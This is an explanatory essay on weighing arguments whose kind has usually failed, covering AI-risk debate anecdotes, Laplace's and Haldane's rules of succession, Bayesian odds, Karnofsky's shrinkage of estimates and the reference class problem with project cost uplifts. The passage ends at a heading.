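# Weighing an argument when arguments of the same form have usually failed

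## What a record of failed arguments is meant to show

A *track record* is a count of how often earlier claims or arguments of a given kind proved right and wrong. An argument from track record uses the results of earlier claims to predict how a new claim of the same kind will turn out. Investors use it to doubt the current boom, and newspaper readers use it to doubt warnings of disaster. This is often sensible. A physicist who hears of a new perpetual motion machine does not need to study the drawings, since every earlier machine of the kind failed. But the same inference also lets people dismiss a claim without looking at the evidence for it, and an observer may find it hard to tell the two uses apart. The question is how much a track record should weigh against the evidence for the claim itself.

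### Coffee and moonshine

In 2024 the essayist Scott Alexander wrote about an argument he often met in debates over the dangers of AI: people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so the present fears about AI will prove unfounded too. Other versions used overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee. Alexander could not find an interpretation that made the argument work. He parodied it by imagining a person who once wrongly believed that halibut were not fish, and concluding from that mistake that AI is a kind of fish.

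He then noticed that an argument from his own side, which he had at first thought a fair warning, had much the same form. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction that would release it. So experts who call superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) impossible may also be wrong. Put unkindly, the argument is that people were once wrong about what was possible, and therefore superintelligence is possible.

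Both anecdotes are less simple than their use suggests. The kings and queens in the coffee story feared coffeehouses because people would plot revolution there, and coffeehouse organising did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that he thought physicists were unlikely ever to get commercially useful energy out of the atom, and *Nature* reported him as calling such hopes "the merest moonshine". He was thinking of the new method of firing protons at atoms with an accelerator, which consumes far more energy than it yields. He was right about that method, but wrong to extend his doubt to any method that might come later.

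Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. While crossing a London street soon afterwards (historians dispute the exact day), he realized that if an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep the reaction going. He knew of no such element. His first candidate, beryllium, does not work, and the patent he applied for in 1934 relied on particles that nobody had observed. He needed fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered only at the end of 1938. Given what was known in 1934, it was quite reasonable to call his scheme a long shot.

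Alexander considered several things that one such story might establish. It might be an existence proof that fears can be groundless or that experts can be wrong. That refutes only an opponent who claims complete certainty, and few do. Pointing to a lottery winner gives nobody else a reason to expect to win. Or the story might remind people of other panics that came to little, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people have also worried too little or too late about things like tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. The Rutherford story has counterexamples too, because some things that experts declared impossible, such as perpetual motion, really are impossible. Since anyone can pick examples of either kind, a speaker who uses the story as a reminder would have to show that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers, or that mistaken verdicts of impossibility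 are more common than correct ones.

Alexander thought that nobody had made such a comparison and that perhaps nobody could. He added that if people insisted on it, most ordinary discussion would have to stop. His standard was right, but he was probably too pessimistic about meeting it. The comparison looks hopeless across all panics in history, but people can count cases for narrower kinds of claim, and some have done so for claims such as dated forecasts about a technology or predictions about a market.

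### The inference in steps

Take the coffee and the neutrons away and what remains is an *argument form*, the pattern of reasoning that several arguments share apart from their particular subjects. With a proper count in place of the single anecdote, the inference runs like this:

1. Past arguments of form F mostly had false conclusions.
2. This argument has form F.
3. So the conclusion of this argument is probably false.

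Premise 1 is a claim about history, so we can test it by collecting the cases and counting them. The count can mislead because some cases are more likely than others to enter the record, which statisticians call a *selection effect*. The count also depends on how each outcome is scored. Strictly, a *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted on the warning. A warning that people heeded in time can look the same afterwards, since the harm did not happen in either case.

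The coffee argument is weakest at premise 2, which classifies the present case with past ones. Fears about AI and fears about coffee are alike in that both are fears. But fears about AI also resemble those of the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then warned against it, because in both cases some of the people who developed the technology raised the alarm. The past cases treated as comparable to the present one are the *reference class*, and choosing a different class can give a very different count. Testing premise 2 therefore means checking whether the similarity that puts a case in the class is related to how such cases turn out.

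Even if both premises are granted, 3 does not follow automatically. One has to turn "mostly" into a number and combine it with whatever else one knows about the present case, which may be a typical member of its class or an obvious exception. The person weighing this knowledge may also be a poor judge of it. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning *higher-order evidence*, to distinguish it from evidence about the subject. If many clever people have found arguments of form F convincing and been wrong, that is higher-order evidence for the next clever person who finds one convincing.

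People also confuse two versions of premise 1. In the version above, the earlier *conclusions* were mostly false. Often people have shown only that the earlier *arguments* were bad, which is a weaker claim and does not lead to 3. Discrediting an argument leaves its conclusion as likely as it was before anyone made the argument. If a man forecasts rain whenever his knee aches, and his knee has nothing to do with the weather, the ache should not change our estimate of the chance of rain, which still depends on the season.

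Even a claim that is probably false may be unsafe to ignore. Campaigners on AI risk still tell a sequel to the Szilard story that illustrates this. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, says that Szilard took his idea to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who put it to the more eminent Enrico Fermi. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" Asked what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when pressed again, he put it at 10 percent. Rabi would not accept that 10 percent was remote. The two men could agree on the number and still disagree about what to do, because that depends on what would happen if the unlikely thing came true.

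### A record of what?

People who cite past failures can mean that a type of conclusion, a type of argument, or the person arguing has a poor record, and they seldom make clear which. Perpetual motion machines show how a type of conclusion can have a poor record. Inventors have used designs with wheels, magnets and water to argue that a machine will run for ever, and that conclusion has been false every time, so the next inventor's particular reasoning hardly matters.

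A record of a type of argument includes arguments for different conclusions. Take the reasoning "no method we know of works, so no method ever will", which is roughly how Rutherford went from the limits of accelerators to a claim about all future methods. People who used it to rule out heavier-than-air flight were wrong, but anyone who used it to rule out perpetual motion was right. To learn how far to trust this reasoning, one would have to gather the cases in which people used it, whatever they were trying to prove.

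A record of failed arguments can also be meant to show that the arguer is unreliable. Suppose an investment adviser has predicted a crash every January for ten years and there has been one crash. That is a good reason to give little weight to the adviser's word, but a much weaker reason to ignore figures the adviser has put together that anyone can check, because the figures do not depend on the adviser's judgment in the same way.

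Much of the confusion in arguments about AI comes from treating one kind of record as if it were another. The coffee story belongs at most to a record of conclusions of the type "this new thing is dangerous". A king who feared conspirators in coffeehouses and a computer scientist who fears losing control of a machine have almost nothing in common in how they reason, so the king's error cannot discredit the computer scientist's reasoning. Other people distrust warnings about AI because they come from the technology industry, which has oversold things before, such as cryptocurrency. That objection relies on the record of the arguers. It may be fair, but it does not apply to people outside the industry who make the same case.

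### Forms that a record can discredit and forms that it cannot

Whether a record can count against an argument form at all depends on the form. An argument is deductively *valid* when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Szilard's central idea fits this mould:

1. If an element gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, with enough to spare for those that escape, then a large enough mass of it will sustain a chain reaction.
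2. Beryllium is such an element.
3. So a large enough mass of beryllium will sustain a chain reaction.

The conclusion is false for beryllium, but the same reasoning gives a true conclusion for a suitable form of uranium. The beryllium failure is not evidence against the reasoning, because a valid argument can have a false conclusion only if a premise is false, and here premise 2 is false. If Szilard had tried ninety elements and been wrong about every one, the form would still have been valid. The failures would have given reason to doubt premise 2, by suggesting that elements of this kind are rare or that Szilard was too quick to think he had found one. That doubt can make the next conclusion much less probable. It also identifies the premise that needs checking, which a general distrust of "arguments like that" does not.

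A non-deductive argument gives its conclusion some support without guaranteeing it. An example is "Share prices have risen for five years, so they will rise next year." The premise can be true and the conclusion false, and we can learn only from experience how often this happens. The track record of such an argument form is therefore the direct measure of its worth. If prices rose in the sixth year only four times in ten, five good years are a poor reason to expect a sixth, even if the inference feels natural.

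A defender can make the share-price argument valid by adding the premise "whatever prices have done for five years they will do in the sixth". The record of failures then no longer counts against the argument's form, but it counts just as strongly against the added premise.

### "This time is different"

The usual reply to a bad record is a *"this time is different" claim*, a claim that the present case will turn out differently from similar past cases. The phrase comes from the stock market, where people nearly always use it as an accusation, and is traditionally credited to the fund manager John Templeton.

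The warning has been credited to Templeton since at least 1987. In a memo to clients, *This Time It's Different*, the investor Howard Marks (2019) quotes a *New York Times* article of 11 October 1987 in which the journalist Anise Wallace reported Templeton's view that "this time it's different" were the four most dangerous words in investing. Marks points out that the article appeared eight days before the worst one-day fall in the history of the American market. *The four most expensive words in the English language*, a collection of early printed uses on Barry Popik's website, includes a *Miami Herald* piece from February of that year in which a speaker named Kern remarks that "they" say this time is different and that it never is. Templeton made the warning famous, but he may well not have been the first to give it.

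Templeton's own version is also milder than the proverb. In *16 Rules for Investment Success*, Templeton (1993) warned against the investor who says "this time is different" "when in fact it's virtually a ...". That condition makes the rule nearly a truism, because anyone who calls a repeat different is wrong by definition. The difficulty is in recognising a repeat. In the 1987 article that Marks quotes, Templeton conceded that people who say things are different are right 20 percent of the time.

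The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff gave the phrase "this time is different" its academic standing, first using it as the title of a working paper on eight centuries of financial crises. In *This Time is Different*, they observed that major defaults on government debt tend to come years or decades apart, and that the long gaps let investors and policymakers believe the danger has passed for good. Their 2009 book of the same name covers sixty-six countries and describes a "syndrome", the firm belief that financial crises happen to other people, in other countries, at other times.

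By May 2026 people were using the phrase about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *'Nobody knows anything' and 'this time is different'*, found it everywhere in talk about the AI economy, and summed up the 2009 book as showing that governments and investors who thought themselves safe from past crises "were always proven wrong". The difference between this "always" and Templeton's one in five matters a lot in practice, because no evidence about the present case is worth reading if such claims never come true, but some evidence could be enough if one in five does.

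Templeton's figure can illustrate how much, although there is no sign that he got it by counting. The reference class here is all the occasions on which investors said that this time was different. The *base rate* is the share of cases in a reference class that had the outcome in question. Here that is the share in which the investors were right, which is 20 percent. *Reference class forecasting* means predicting the present case from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. Its simplest form would put the investors' chance of being right this time at 20 percent, without further adjustment.

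Going further requires *object-level evidence*, which is evidence about the case itself, such as the earnings of the companies whose shares have risen. The *prior odds* are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering this evidence. Here they are 20 percent divided by 80 percent, or 1 to 4. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If strong earnings are twice as probable in a boom that really is different as in one that is not, the odds rise to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three, and the claim is still more likely to be false than true. A likelihood ratio of 8 would bring the odds to 2 to 1 in favour. Even odds require a likelihood ratio of 4, or 19 if the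 base rate is 5 percent instead of 20.

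## How to turn past failures into a probability

Templeton's one in five was a round figure. Suppose instead that someone has found 40 earlier claims of the same kind and confirmed that 2 of them came true (leaving aside for now the dispute over which claims to count). The obvious estimate of the next claim's probability is 2/40, or 5 percent. But 40 cases are only a sample. Even if such claims succeed 10 percent of the time in the long run, more than a fifth of samples of that size would contain 2 or fewer successes.

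### The rule of succession

If s of n past cases succeeded, Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* puts the probability of success in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 2 successes in 40 cases, that is 3/42, or about 7 percent.

One can derive the rule without calculus. A ball thrown at random onto a line marks the unknown success rate, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. Another ball is thrown for each past claim, and the claim counts as true if its ball lands to the left of the marker. After 40 throws, 2 balls lie to the left. The marker and the 40 balls divide the line into 42 gaps, and as long as nobody has measured the gaps, the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. Three of the gaps lie to the left of the marker, so the probability that the next claim is true is 3/42.

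This assumes that the marker is equally likely to land anywhere, so that before any cases are seen, a high success rate is considered as likely as a low one. The more general *beta-binomial model* describes the starting opinion with two numbers, a and b, which act as counts of imaginary successes and failures added to the real ones. After s successes in n cases, the probability of success in the next case is (a + s)/(a + b + n). Laplace's rule is the special case in which a and b are both 1. Someone who starts with a = 1 and b = 9 expects one success in ten, and after the same 40 cases arrives at 3/50, or 6 percent.

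A probability of 3/42 is the same as odds of 3 to 39, or 1 to 13. As with Templeton's figure, we multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which statisticians call the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes the odds 3 to 13, a probability of about 19 percent. Reaching 50 percent takes a ratio of 13, and reaching 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, takes 9 × 13 = 117. That is a high ratio for a single finding, but ratios multiply, so three findings with a ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125.

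We can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the findings are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online guide to mathematics, gives the example of a traveller who guesses whether Andrew or Betty has come to the airport from the colour of the car, a honk, and whether the car was there first. The traveller may multiply the three ratios only if, for instance, Betty is no more likely to be late on days when she drives the blue car. People often miss such connections. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* reports experiments in which people who had to combine a lot of evidence in their heads overvalued redundant testimony or counted it twice.

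### A record with no successes

If none of the 40 claims came true, anyone who takes the observed rate of zero as the probability can never change their mind, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) took up this problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* after Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a genetic metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. She was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test never gave false positives, she would certainly have had the disorder. But the disorder affected only about one baby in 250,000, so even a very rare error was a more likely explanation. Using what they knew about the test, they put the chance of a false positive at 1 in 14,000, which made the probability that Casey had the disorder about 5 percent.

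For a claim whose 40 predecessors all failed, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/42, or 2.4 percent. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed representing ignorance by setting a and b to one half instead, which suits things that happen either nearly always or nearly never. This gives 0.5/41, or 1.2 percent, so the choice between two respectable ways of representing ignorance changes the estimate by about a factor of two. Raising the claim to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 41 on Laplace's assumption and 81 on Jeffreys's.

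Both leave out the possibility that claims of this kind are never true. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next 41 claims will all fail too is only one half, and over a long enough future a success becomes certain. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a remedy that Haldane, a British scientist, proposed in 1932. He reserved half of the starting probability for the hypothesis that the pattern has no exceptions. If that hypothesis is true, 40 failures in a row are certain, while under Laplace's assumption they had a chance of only 1 in 41. The likelihood ratio is therefore 41, and the probability of "never" rises from 1/2 to 41/42. The next claim can succeed only if "never" is false, which has a probability of 1/42, and even then its chance of success is 1/42, so its overall probability is 1 in 1,764.

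| Starting assumption | 2 true of 40 | 0 true of 40 | 0 true of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (a = b = 1) | 7.1% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Jeffreys (a = b = ½) | 6.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Haldane (half on "never", otherwise Laplace) | 7.1% | 0.06% | 2.0% |
| One success in ten expected (a = 1, b = 9) | 6.0% | 2.0% | 6.7% |

With two successes on record, the choice of starting assumption hardly changes the answer. Haldane's figure is the same as Laplace's, because a single success rules out the possibility that arguments of this form never succeed. With no successes, the choice can change the answer by a factor of 40.

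Statisticians disagree about which default to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour Laplace's. Winkler and colleagues argue that no default is uninformative when the count is zero, and that people should use what they know instead. That seems better here, since hardly anyone would give a new perpetual motion machine an even chance before looking at the record.

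An even chance is also a poor starting point for ambitious projects, as Davidson (2021) shows in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson wanted a starting estimate of how long it would take to build AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Laplace's rule, with each year of research as one trial, would have given the field's founders in 1956 a 91 percent chance of success within ten years. The figure is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly trials. Davidson instead sets the chance for the first trial from the history of comparable projects. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* changes the rule itself so that the result doesn't depend on the time unit.

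Laplace knew that his rule left out relevant knowledge. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that people who mock the calculation usually omit this qualification.

### Forty failures or five

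Laplace's rule treats every case as a separate test. But 40 columnists who predict the same crash in the same spring from the same figures have in effect made one prediction. Suppose the 40 failures came from 5 episodes of 8 claims each, and the claims in each episode had to be either all true or all false. The record then contains only 5 independent failures, and the rule gives a probability of 1/7, or 14 percent, instead of 2.4 percent. The odds are 1 to 6 instead of 1 to 41, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 33 percent instead of 7 percent.

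Claims are seldom so strongly correlated. Survey statisticians who interview several members of one household correct for a similar problem by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is the correlation between them. With eight claims to an episode and a correlation of 0.5, 40 failures count as about 9 independent ones, and the rule gives 9 percent. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 24, and the rule gives 4 percent. This is a rough guide, because nobody knows the correlation for a collection of old predictions.

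At a correlation of 0.5, the same correction for clusters shrinks the record with two successes to 0.44 successes in 8.9 cases and raises the probability of the next claim from 7 to 13 percent. That raises the claim's odds as much as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would.

This leniency applies only to claims that belong to a new episode. If a forty-first columnist predicts the same crash from the same figures, the other forty failures count against that prediction about as strongly as a past record can.

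### Counting the same thing twice

A defender may accept odds of 1 to 13 and reply that this claim, at least, has confident experts behind it and a plausible story. If all 40 earlier claims had these too, the features were as common among the 38 false claims as among the 2 true ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 13. Fuggetta, in *Hume's Likelihood Ratios*, calls such evidence neutral.

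Every claim in the count had confident experts behind it, so 1 in 14 is already the success rate of claims with such support. A defender may still adjust for the experts' confidence because, among all the claims that anybody makes, true ones may well attract confident experts three times as often as false ones. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 13 by 3 gives a probability of 19 percent, which seems to allow for the record but counts the experts' confidence twice.

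A feature of the present claim counts in its favour only if it was more common among the successes in the class than among the failures. Suppose both of the true claims had a working prototype, but only 19 of the 38 false ones did. The raw frequencies are 100 and 50 percent, a ratio of 2, but two successes are too few to justify 100 percent. Applying the rule of succession to each group gives 3/4 and 20/40, a ratio of 1.5, so having a prototype raises the claim's probability from 7 percent to about 10 percent.

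In criminal trials over rare events, where every possible cause is rare too, it also matters where the calculation includes that rarity. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio’s of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, suggest putting the rarity of both competing causes in the prior odds. They suspect that people commit more fallacies when the rarity of one cause goes into a likelihood ratio instead.

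Sceptics also double-count past failures. A sceptic may lower a claim's probability to 7 percent because similar claims have failed, then dismiss a successful experiment on the grounds that such claims always turn out false. The 7 percent already accounts for those failures. A better reason to discount the experiment would be that many of the failed claims also had successful experiments.

### "Not yet" and "never"

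Many poor records consist of predictions with dates. If someone predicts that a thing will happen by 1980, then by 1990, then by 2000, each missed date refutes only the claim that it would happen by then. The failures don't show that it will never happen, though people conclude this after enough of them.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analyse a search that works the same way. There is an 80 percent chance that a letter is in a desk, and if it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67 percent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 percent to 17. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33 percent. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* explains the numbers by adding two imaginary locked drawers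 to stand for the 20 percent chance that the letter is elsewhere, which makes ten equally likely places. After n empty drawers, 10 − n places remain, of which 8 − n are in the desk.

The same reasoning applies if the drawers are decades and the letter is an invention with an 80 percent chance of arriving within eighty years. In each of the first four decades, enthusiasts predicted that it would arrive by the decade's end, and they were wrong every time. Those four failures are half as likely if the invention will arrive within the eighty years as if it will not. This likelihood ratio of 1/2 reduces the odds that it will arrive in that period from 4:1 to 2:1, so it probably still will. It is also more likely to arrive in the fifth decade than it was to arrive in the first. Falk and colleagues give the example of police searching a neighbourhood for an escaped prisoner. The police are right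 to grow more alert with each house they search without finding him, even though he is less and less likely to be in the neighbourhood.

The chance for the next decade rises only because the searcher knows there are just eight drawers. The rule of succession assumes no such limit. Both methods happen to give 1/6 for the fifth drawer after four failures, but after seven failures the rule gives 1/9 for the next drawer and the desk calculation gives 1/3. For most predicted events, nobody knows of a final period after which the event can't happen, so repeated failure should lower the chance for the next period.

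How much the probability of success should fall after repeated failures depends on how soon anyone had reason to expect success. In Davidson's model, with the parameter *a* set to 1, a yearly chance that starts at 1 in N becomes 1 in N + n after n years of failure. Forty years of failure therefore reduce a starting chance of 1 in 2, which Laplace uses, to 1 in 42, but they reduce a starting chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 340.

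A forecaster can give "never" a probability only by reserving some for it at the start, as Haldane did and as Davidson does for the possibility that the technology is impossible. If the reserve is 10 percent, forty years without success raise it to 82 percent for someone who began with Laplace's even chance of success in the first year, but only to 11 percent for someone who began with a chance of 1 in 300. Missed dates are therefore strong evidence for "never" only for people who had good reason to expect success by those dates.

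### When the claim is a number

When a claim is an estimate, such as what it costs a charity to save a life, the reference class supplies an average and a spread instead of a success rate. An estimate that looks too good can then be corrected by pulling it towards the average. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

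Karnofsky's everyday example was BeerAdvocate, a website that rated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scored only about 3.97, while one with a hundred scored 4.88. The extra reviews work like the imaginary cases in the beta-binomial model.

A charity estimate does not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used its likely error instead. Assume that the true values in the class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance v. Assume also that the estimate x has a normally distributed error with variance e. The best guess is then

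(m/v + x/e) / (1/v + 1/e)

which is an average of m and x that gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. Take a class with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 as well, the best guess is 5. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 8, with 2 it is 2, and with 10 it is only about 0.1.

Independent confirmation makes up for some of the noise. Four independent estimates of 10, each with a standard deviation of 2, are together as precise as one with a standard deviation of 1, so the best guess rises from 2 to 5. If all four share the same error, the best guess stays at 2. The adjustment also helps when comparing many options, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's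 essay as one proposed solution.

Karnofsky extended this to claims backed by so little evidence that the standard deviation of the error equals the claimed value, X. The formula then reduces to X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. The larger an unsupported claim is, the less reason there is to act on it. He offered this as an answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

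In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord of the charity group Giving What We Can agreed that estimates need adjusting but objected to the assumed distribution. He said the right prior in the mugging case is neither normal nor log-normal (normal on a scale of multiples). Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5 percent, then calculated the cost per life at a typical charity. The answer was $260 if cost per life varied by a factor of 10 across the middle 95 percent of charities, and $4,500 if it varied by a factor of 10,000.

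Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior was more reasonable in such cases than Ord thought, and that most of the essay's arguments did not depend on that prior. He thought the formula was best used to argue against relying on formal calculations and for rules of thumb, such as asking for more evidence when a claim would require more action.

The reply works for the general lesson that shakier estimates deserve less weight. It works less well for the mugging result, which requires the error to grow as fast as the claim and enormous values to be practically absent from the class. If the error's standard deviation stays at 1, the best guess is X/2, and bigger claims deserve a bigger response. If a few members of the class are thousands of times better than the average, a very high estimate may belong to one of them.

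## Which past cases count as the same

So far we have assumed that the 40 earlier claims are of the same kind. In practice, someone has to decide which claims belong together, and the count depends on that decision. A company's promise of commercial fusion power by 2040 is a forecast about energy, a forecast by people who need investors, and a forecast more than ten years ahead. Each of these kinds of forecast may have a different track record. Every case belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*.

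### The narrowest class

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave what is still the usual rule, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule guards against crude generalisation. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, retell how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the club, and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so she may have thought he was probably an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, and in the narrower class of black men in the club without a uniform, none were attendants.

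The rule fails when a case belongs to two narrow classes and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert give a version of an old puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are former boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three of the spectators are Canadian, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is both a former scout and a Canadian. The probability that he got in without paying is 99 percent if we treat him as a spectator, 10 percent if we treat him as a scout and 33 percent if we treat him as a Canadian. The narrowest class, Canadian former scouts, doesn't help because Alfred is its only member.

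These figures settle whether Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the figures would no longer settle the question. Still, information about how two classes overlap can be more useful than a rule for choosing between them.

Reichenbach also left open what "reliable" means. An insurer who wants to know the chance that Alice will die within a year can match her age, then her weight, then her medical conditions. After each match, the people left in the class are more like Alice, but there are fewer of them, and no one else is identical to her. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed stopping when no further division would change the rate. But Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite amount of data can confirm that a class has reached that point.

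### A problem for every kind of probability

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem of choosing a class is not limited to *frequentism*, and that the other interpretations of probability have it in another form. Frequentism defines a probability as the share of cases in a class with a given outcome, so it needs a class from the start.

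The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, but the possibilities can be divided into cases in more than one way. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the choice of evidence. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which features belong to the set-up. Subjectivists, for whom a probability is a person's degree of belief, can avoid this problem by permitting any beliefs that are consistent with each other. Hájek replies that such a theory doesn't explain why anyone should act on those beliefs. Subjectivists who then require beliefs to match known frequencies must still choose which frequencies to use.

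This matters to forecasters who hope to do without a reference class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that when no reference class exists, as with a war with North Korea, decision-makers can still use Bayesian methods to express their beliefs as probabilities. But these methods don't determine what those probabilities should be. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly points out that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which facts ought to constrain the belief.

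Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. We can't give the chance that John Smith will live to 61, only the chance given that he is, say, a consumptive Englishman aged 50. This makes people say which class they are using, but they still have to choose it.

### Is it a real problem?

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, September 2026) says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". It treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which picks out some features of a case and turns them into a number. A method is *calibrated* on a set of cases if its probabilities for those cases add up to the number of events that happen. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so forecasters can choose one they expect to be calibrated on the sets that matter for the decision.

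This works well at the rodeo. An organiser who gives every spectator a 99 percent chance of having dodged the fee correctly expects 990 dodgers, which is enough to work out the lost takings. A scoutmaster who wants to know how many of the ten scouts to tell off should use 10 percent. Neither is wrong, and their estimates don't conflict.

Höltgen's reason also holds up well where people make the same sort of prediction thousands of times. Suppose a hospital has two models for predicting which patients will be readmitted. Both fit the records in every class of patients that anyone has checked, yet they often disagree. Roth and Tolbert take the patients to whom one model gives a clearly higher probability than the other. The two models' average forecasts for that group differ, so at least one must be wrong about it, and the hospital can use the records to find out which. Correcting the faulty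 model makes it more accurate overall, and the hospital can repeat the procedure until few large disagreements remain. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 records would be enough to bring the forecasts of two fairly good models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

None of this helps with Alfred, and Roth and Tolbert say so plainly. Höltgen concedes nearly as much: for someone who makes only a few grave decisions, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer, calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for. A good past record still gives some reason to trust a method's next prediction, but Höltgen's own formula shows how many cases that takes. Suppose a method's forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average. In samples of 200 cases, at most about one in ten would make the error look smaller than 5 points. With 40 cases, the formula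 guarantees only that fewer than two samples in three would do so. (The true share is lower, since the formula gives an upper limit.)

So the problem largely goes away for insurers and hospitals. But someone who wants to know whether this boom or this warning is the exception has only one case and a short record, which puts them in much the same position as the person judging Alfred.

### Reference class forecasting, step by step

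Planners of large projects face single cases all the time. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how they can use a reference class anyway:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Collect the outcomes and work out how often each occurred.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

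The forecaster makes no attempt to predict the particular strikes, floods or design changes that will delay the project.

The method grew out of the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman liked to explain it with a story about a failure of his own. In the 1970s he was working with a team in Israel on a high-school textbook about judgment and decision-making. He asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated the current team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and schools hardly ever used the textbook.

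The expert already knew all this when writing down a much shorter estimate, but had been asked a different question. The statistics were only one person's recollection of an unstated number of teams, so the story is better as an illustration of the method than as proof that it works.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi applied the method to British transport projects. They sorted finished projects into categories and worked out how much planners should add to a new budget, which Flyvbjerg called an uplift. For rail, a planner who accepts a 50 percent risk of going over budget adds 40 percent, and one who accepts only a 10 percent risk adds 68 percent. A metro line with an estimated cost of £300 million gets a budget of £420 million or £504 million, depending on which of these risks the funder accepts.

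Roads have a better record, and the corresponding uplifts are 15 and 45 percent, so the choice of class can change a budget considerably. Flyvbjerg's scheme puts guided buses on wheels with the roads and guided buses on tracks with the railways. At a 50 percent risk, a busway estimated at £100 million would need £115 million if it counts as a road and £140 million if it counts as a railway. He allows managers a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the managers in the class did.

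The engineering firm Ove Arup first used the uplifts in October 2004, in a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup calculated that the budget would have to be £357 million for a 50 percent chance of not being exceeded, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Even those sums might be too low, because the uplifts came from projects that had reached the decision to build, and the tram had not.

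### The feeling of being unique

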